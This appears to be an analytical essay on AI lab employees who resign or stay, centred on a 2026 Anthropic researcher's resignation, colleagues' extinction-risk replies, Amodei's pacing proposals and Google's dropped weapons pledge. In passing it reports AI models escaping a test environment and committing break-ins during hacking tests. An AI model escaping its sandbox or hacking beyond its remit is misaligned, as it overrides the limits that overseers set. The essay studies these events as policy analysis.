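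Employees who stayed at Google could not easily have saved the pledge. Pichai had announced it as a policy, and the company's leaders could withdraw it whenever they liked. Most staff learned of the change after the leaders had made it. By then many of the organisers had left and Google had closed many of the channels they had used. A new campaign would also have had no deadline, because staff would have been opposing the removal of a sentence from a web page rather than a contract, as in 2018, and the removal did no immediate harm.

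Hassabis was in a much stronger position. He had sold DeepMind to Google in 2014 on the understanding that nobody would use its AI for military purposes, and he signed the same weapons pledge as Dean in 2018. Turner recounts that Hassabis tried to win DeepMind a partly independent legal structure and, when Pichai refused, decided it was better to rely on trust and a say in decisions. Yet he co-wrote the post that removed Google's pledge. He later told staff that the principles had not really changed and that Google still weighed benefits against harms. He also argued that democracies need AI companies to work with their governments.

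Turner replies that if years of taking part in Google's decisions did not produce one binding limit in the 2026 contract, it is hard to see when they would. Hassabis may have prevented something worse, and the drone contest shows that Google's leaders could still say no. But the contract sets no binding limits on the Pentagon's lawful use of the models, so he cannot have prevented much in that case. An insider who justifies her job by her influence ought to be able to name a decision that went differently because of her, and neither Hassabis nor Dean has publicly named one on this contract. Dean left Google in August 2026 but did not publicly say that the contract was the reason.

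Turner had proposed a way to make a promise harder to withdraw. His 25-page plan would have set up a seven-seat review body under the chief scientist, with two seats for the cloud business. Pichai could overrule the body, but Google would have to disclose this to its AI staff in a yearly report. Abolishing the body would require advance notice and a list of unresolved violations. This would not have stopped a determined chief executive, but it would have given staff time to protest before the decision. Legal experts liked the plan, and Hassabis asked two senior policy employees to assess it, but Turner never heard what they thought.

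The union might give staff a more lasting voice, since Google could not abolish it on its own. But under British law, a union that wins compulsory recognition gains the right to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. DeepMind's staff could negotiate about military contracts only if Google agreed to discuss them, so they would still need some of the leverage that Google's employees had in 2018.

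## Jacob Coxon's resignation and the colleagues who stayed

Alex Turner campaigned inside Google for two months before he gave up and left. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after only about four months there. Several senior colleagues then said publicly that he was right about the danger, and kept working there.

Coxon, who was 27, had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In seven posts on X, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence. Nolan quotes him saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that Anthropic's staff did understand the stakes but were racing to build superintelligence first because they believed no rival would act as responsibly.

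Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon did not call the safety work at either company fake. Coxon thought it was too weak for the pressure the companies were under, and that they should not be deciding alone whether to build such AI. According to the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*, Coxon suggested that a solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

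Coxon said he was leaving the industry, but he did not ask everyone else to leave. The Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he urged other researchers to rethink their work and consider using "this moment to call for different conditions". Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had not told the public what to do about the danger. That is a fair criticism where ordinary readers are concerned, but Coxon did suggest something his former colleagues could do without resigning.

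### How much Coxon had seen

Coxon told Axios that he left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested. paddo cites a report that he joined only in July, and critics who say he stayed six weeks. By any of these accounts, he knew OpenAI much better than Anthropic.

He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected it to do so later, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". His main complaint did not depend on this prediction, because a company that follows all its own safety rules can still lose control of a superintelligence if nobody knows how to control one.

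Coxon still held OpenAI shares, and a ban on improving models would probably make them less valuable, so his proposal went against his financial interest. He also criticised OpenAI as harshly as its main rival, which weakens any suspicion that he wanted to hurt that rival.

### What his colleagues confirmed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within hours. He wrote that Coxon was correct, that staff really did believe AI could kill all humans, and that he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that such a plan was not clearly on track.

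Coxon had written that people building AI thought it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, a shorter period than Hubinger's ten years. If Hubinger's 10% were spread evenly over those ten years, about 4% would fall before the end of 2030. Hubinger gave no such breakdown and may think some years much more dangerous than others, but he did not endorse Coxon's date.

Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote a longer reply in a personal capacity. He said that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years, and that more senior employees are generally more worried. He wrote that developers have methods that nudge models towards better behaviour but nothing that reliably aligns them. Their plan, as far as they have one, is to make models good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people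 can align today's models. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that a third Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

These replies are good evidence of what people at Anthropic believe and of the state of the company's plans, since the staff are best placed to know both. They are much weaker evidence that AI will escape control. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks Coxon was sincere and that many employees of frontier companies share his views. But Lambert thinks that people at these companies, especially Anthropic, work with a "religious energy" that distorts their forecasts. He considers extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, though he takes seriously the risk of AI-caused disasters such as attacks on critical infrastructure.

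If Lambert is right, the agreement of three colleagues with Coxon adds little evidence that AI could cause extinction, because they may all have absorbed the view from one another. But the fear extends beyond company staff. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by AI Impacts in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI.

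Nobody has published a survey showing how many employees agree with Coxon. In July, more than 1,300 people across the frontier companies had signed a letter asking for ways to slow AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic employ about 9,300 people, so even if every signature had come from those two companies, only about 14% of their staff would have signed. Some who did not sign may have agreed with the letter, but the signatures do not show that a majority wanted to slow down.

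### Why they stayed

Marks said he does safety research at Anthropic because he hopes it will reduce the chance of extinction. He said the companies keep going because of commercial incentives and the belief that less responsible developers would otherwise get there first. He did not say that either was a good enough reason, and he wrote that many staff "desperately want to slow down".

In his reply to Coxon, Hubinger offered no reason for staying beyond his belief that Anthropic was trying its best. His earlier posts help explain why he stayed. On his Effective Altruism Forum page, he called Anthropic "very good" and told readers to take into account that he worked there. In *evhub's shortform*, he asked the public what Anthropic should do differently, because one of his team's core responsibilities was to find places where the company might be making safety mistakes. He added that suggestions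 to shut the company down would not be very useful to him because he had already heard them.

Someone inside a company can look for its mistakes better than almost any outsider, which gives a person who distrusts the company a reason to work there. But managers may not correct the mistakes that person finds. And a team at Anthropic more or less has to take the company's existence as settled, so it can't do much about the possibility that the company shouldn't exist.

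Hubinger and Coxon may have disagreed less than their choices suggest. Coxon's work made models more powerful, so on his own view of the danger, most of its effects were harmful. Hubinger's work was meant to reduce the danger. They could agree on every fact about Anthropic and both conclude that Coxon should leave and Hubinger should stay. Their verdicts on the company are also compatible, because a company can try its best and still act irresponsibly if its best is not good enough.

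Coxon and Hubinger may have disagreed about the argument that a less careful rival would build superintelligence anyway. Stanciuc interprets Coxon's resignation as a judgment that this argument did not justify staying, and Hubinger's reply as a judgment that it did. But Hubinger did not mention rivals in that reply, and his team's work could be worth doing even if the argument fails.

### How Amodei responded

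On 12 September, four days after the resignation, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower AI development. In PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026), he says that even one or two extra years for alignment research before models reach critical capabilities "could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". The next day he complained that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks, in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). According to paddo, he also told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

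They even shared some of Coxon's unease about who was in charge. Coxon had written that nobody should launch the last stage of the race "from a private company's Slack" (its office chat). In *Anthropic CEO Says He’s 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies*, an article on the conservative site Townhall, Bolt (2026) reports that Amodei was also uncomfortable with private control and suggested joint governance rather than control by the government alone.

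They disagreed about the remedy. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban, but Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In his September essay, as paddo describes it, Anthropic would set its own pace and invite evaluators to watch. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed giving outsiders far more power through laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. He also wanted companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he still opposed a general pause.

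Amodei's argument for delay makes his own position harder to defend. If an extra year would greatly reduce the risk, a company that brings critical capabilities a year closer greatly increases it. He can answer that Anthropic's rivals would develop those capabilities almost as soon without Anthropic. In that case, a meaningful delay requires all of them to slow down together, which is what he asked for. But until they do, an employee who trains Anthropic's models has to rely entirely on the claim that her work hardly changes when those capabilities arrive.

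### How far the warning travelled

| | Jan Leike | Mrinank Sharma | Jacob Coxon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | OpenAI, May 2024 | Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic, September 2026 |
| Job | Co-led the Superalignment team | Led the Safeguards Research Team | Pretraining researcher |
| Views of the post | 6.1 million | About 1 million in 48 hours | 169 million in about five days |

Leike and Sharma had both led safety teams. Leike said OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. Sharma had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* describes his letter as full of poetry and warning of a world "in peril". Coxon had not led a team and had been at Anthropic for the shortest time, but his post drew about 28 times as many views as Leike's.

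paddo thinks Coxon's warning spread because his colleagues confirmed it, whereas earlier resignations had met with silence from inside the company. That overstates the contrast, since Sam Altman and Greg Brockman both answered Leike in 2024 and agreed that OpenAI's safety work had to improve. But they defended the company, and neither put a number on the chance of human extinction.

There are plenty of other explanations. Lambert compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. By September, the attack on Hugging Face and a run of AI breakthroughs in mathematics had made people more receptive. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive 18 minutes before Coxon's first post, and Daniel Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast the same day. Lambert sees this as ordinary media planning and doubts that anyone involved expected the result.

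Lichtenberg points to anger about data centres. In a recent Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% of respondents said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about rising electricity rates. When Leike resigned in 2024, hardly anyone was tracking public opposition to data centres. Sharma resigned in the month that opinion began to turn against data centres.

Lichtenberg also uses Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. Such a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's huge audience does not make him more credible than Sharma.

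### What was already under way

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | Amodei publishes an essay on how slowly politics responds to AI |
| 28 July | Staff of frontier companies publish the *Pacing the Frontier* letter |
| 7 September | OpenAI's chief scientist says he expects developers to slow down voluntarily |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower development, and other industry leaders back him |
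| 29 September | AI companies sign voluntary commitments with President Trump |
| November | Amodei proposes legislation |
| 3 December | The White House sets deadlines for some of the commitments |
| 4 December | Three major proposals for regulating frontier AI are before Congress, and none is law |

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared six weeks before Coxon resigned, after OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment. Its signers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. There were more than 1,100 of them at first and over 1,300 by the time Coxon left, including Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Marks. So people far more senior than Coxon were already demanding a slowdown when he resigned.

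Amodei had also been moving in this direction. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The Inquirer notes that he already stood out in the industry for demanding that the government vet the most advanced models before release. He might have published the September essay on the same day even if Coxon had stayed, or the resignation might have led him to publish it sooner or word it more strongly. Only drafts of the essay or the recollections of people who worked on it could settle that.

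The same difficulty affects every later event. Within about 48 hours of the resignation, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". A former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. Coxon probably contributed to these reactions. But Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligent models before the resignation, so the resignation did not cause his bill, though Coxon may have drawn more attention to it.

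The voluntary commitments are the hardest to interpret. A week before Coxon resigned, the Trump administration had persuaded the G20 countries to back guidelines for lighter regulation. Three weeks after he resigned, the president signed a voluntary accord with the companies. According to Reuters, six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. The accord looks like a change of course, but its voluntary form is also consistent with the government's dislike of regulation. The same politicians were also under pressure from the November elections, the data centres and the models' break-ins.

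Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that each of the three proposals in Congress would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. We can't know whether Coxon made such a law more likely, because we can't observe what Congress would have done that summer without him.

Coxon's exit clearly prompted Hubinger, Marks and Benton to write that week, since they were replying to his posts. Losing one employee in about 5,000 probably slowed Anthropic very little, and the company could hire a replacement. Nearly all the good he did by leaving therefore depends on what he got other people to say and do.

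### Whether the warning needed people inside

Critics could describe Coxon as a junior researcher who had barely arrived, but they could not say that of Hubinger, the head of alignment science. Only current staff can say whether a company has a plan today, because a former employee's knowledge soon goes out of date. Hubinger was also speaking against his employer's commercial interest, since Anthropic was preparing to go public.

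A rough comparison of three cases supports the idea that leaving and staying are more effective in combination. Sharma left and, as far as the coverage shows, no senior colleague publicly endorsed his warning. The signers of the July letter spoke from inside, and nobody had to leave. Coxon left and insiders confirmed his account, and Lichtenberg judges that politicians from both parties responded more quickly than they had to any earlier episode. But three cases cannot show much, because the timing, wording and public mood also differed.

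The warning could probably have worked without confirmation from inside. Kokotajlo and Kelsey Piper forced OpenAI to change its exit terms with the help of documents that outsiders could check without a current employee's word. The public already knew about the models' break-ins because the companies had disclosed them. Hubinger had published his fears about future models in 2025 under the name evhub, and a journalist looking for confirmation could have quoted him. Former colleagues can also vouch for one another, as many signers of the Right to Warn letter did. Outside evaluators with a legal right of access would be more reliable witnesses than staff who happen to post.

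Insiders may also be less convincing than they seem. People who dismiss talk of extinction as marketing can say that Hubinger was advertising how powerful his company's product would be. Coxon told readers that the fear was "not a marketing stunt", which was easier to believe from someone who had just given up his shares. So it seems that a person who leaves can better show that he is sincere, but only the people who stay can say whether his description is still accurate.

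### Who should leave and who should stay

If the two do depend on each other, it is easy to count the same benefit twice. Suppose, using invented figures, that a resignation alone raises the chance of a good law by 1 percentage point, statements from staff alone also raise it by 1 point, and both together raise it by 5. Each then adds 4 points to what the other would have achieved alone. The person who resigns and the staff who speak can each use that figure when deciding what to do, if they take the other's action as given. But someone advising both has to count the total as 5 points, not 8.

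The need for witnesses also justifies relatively few jobs. A handful of well-placed people confirmed Coxon's account, and another hundred would have added little. An employee who stays to confirm a future warning needs a position that would make her credible, and she has to be willing to speak. Thousands of Anthropic employees said nothing in public about Coxon, so this argument does not justify their staying, although many may have other good reasons to stay.

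It makes sense for people whose daily work increases the danger to leave first, because they give up little they value in the job itself and their departure takes nothing away from safety research. Coxon fits this description well, but the researcher who builds tests for deception does not, provided managers act on her results. She could instead do what Marks did, if her contract and her manager allow it. If they don't, she should not count her value as a witness as a reason to stay.

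Even people who agree that somebody should leave may each wait for somebody else. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that one departure is enough, that everyone who shares the concern gains *b* from it, and that the person who leaves pays a cost *c*. If *N* people decide separately, and all of them are equally likely to stay, they are in balance when the chance *q* that any one of them stays satisfies

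*q^(N − 1) = c ÷ b*

At that point nobody can do better by changing her mind. If the benefit is twice the cost, two people would each leave with 50% probability, so there is a 75% chance that at least one goes. In a larger group of worried colleagues, each relies more on the others. With ten people, each leaves with a probability of only about 7%, and the chance that anyone goes falls to 54%.

They can avoid this by talking to one another and working out who would lose the least by leaving and who has the most to say. Planning a departure also gives those who stay time to decide what they can confirm. However, opponents will call it a campaign, as some did with Coxon. The method will also probably become less effective with use, because fewer people will be surprised the second time a company's head of alignment says that the company has no plan for superintelligence.

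### Agreement from people who keep building

paddo draws a much less hopeful conclusion from the same events. If the chief executive agrees that the technology could kill everyone and goes on building it, his agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". On this reading, the dispute was always about who should be in control, and agreeing with Coxon was a way for Amodei to keep it.

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport was angrier with the colleagues who stayed than with Coxon. He wrote that they had admitted to building what they considered a weapon of mass destruction and had no interest in stopping. That is unfair to Marks, who had said that many staff were desperate to slow down. Newport makes a better argument about the technology itself. He thinks the present danger comes from a narrow kind of AI agent that has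 hacking tools and few safety checks and runs for days without supervision, and that the companies could stop developing such agents with almost no loss of revenue.

If Newport is right, a company can't excuse those agents by saying that restraint would leave it unable to compete. The companies could reply that the summer's break-ins happened during tests of how well models can hack, and that without such tests they would know less about the danger. That would justify running the tests in better isolation, but not giving agents ever more freedom. Newport also doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. Hubinger and Marks fear future superintelligent systems, so giving up today's riskiest agents would address only part of their worry.

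The candour of the researchers who stayed may lend Anthropic legitimacy. People may trust the company more because its researchers are free to say such alarming things, and conclude that the right people are in charge. The same statements also alarmed a Republican senator and gave campaigners a figure to quote, so their net effect is uncertain. They did not deter investors when Anthropic went public two months later. Its valuation was below the nearly $2 trillion that Nolan had reported as possible, but share prices depend on too many things to attribute the difference to Hubinger's statements.

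The companies' actions support paddo more than their statements do. Huamani reports that Anthropic had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", and both companies had paused some of their work after the break-ins. Yet on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. Anthropic was reportedly working on stronger models too.

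Amodei's November proposals are better evidence that the agreement meant something, because a government that could block training could block Anthropic's. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, saw the proposals as an attempt to use regulation against competitors and called them "regulatory capture". Both views could be right, since the same law might restrain Anthropic and hurt smaller rivals more.

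Marks can point to his signature on the July letter, in which he asked for a mechanism that would slow his own employer along with the others. But the signers addressed their request to the government and did not promise to stop work, or to do anything else, if it refused.
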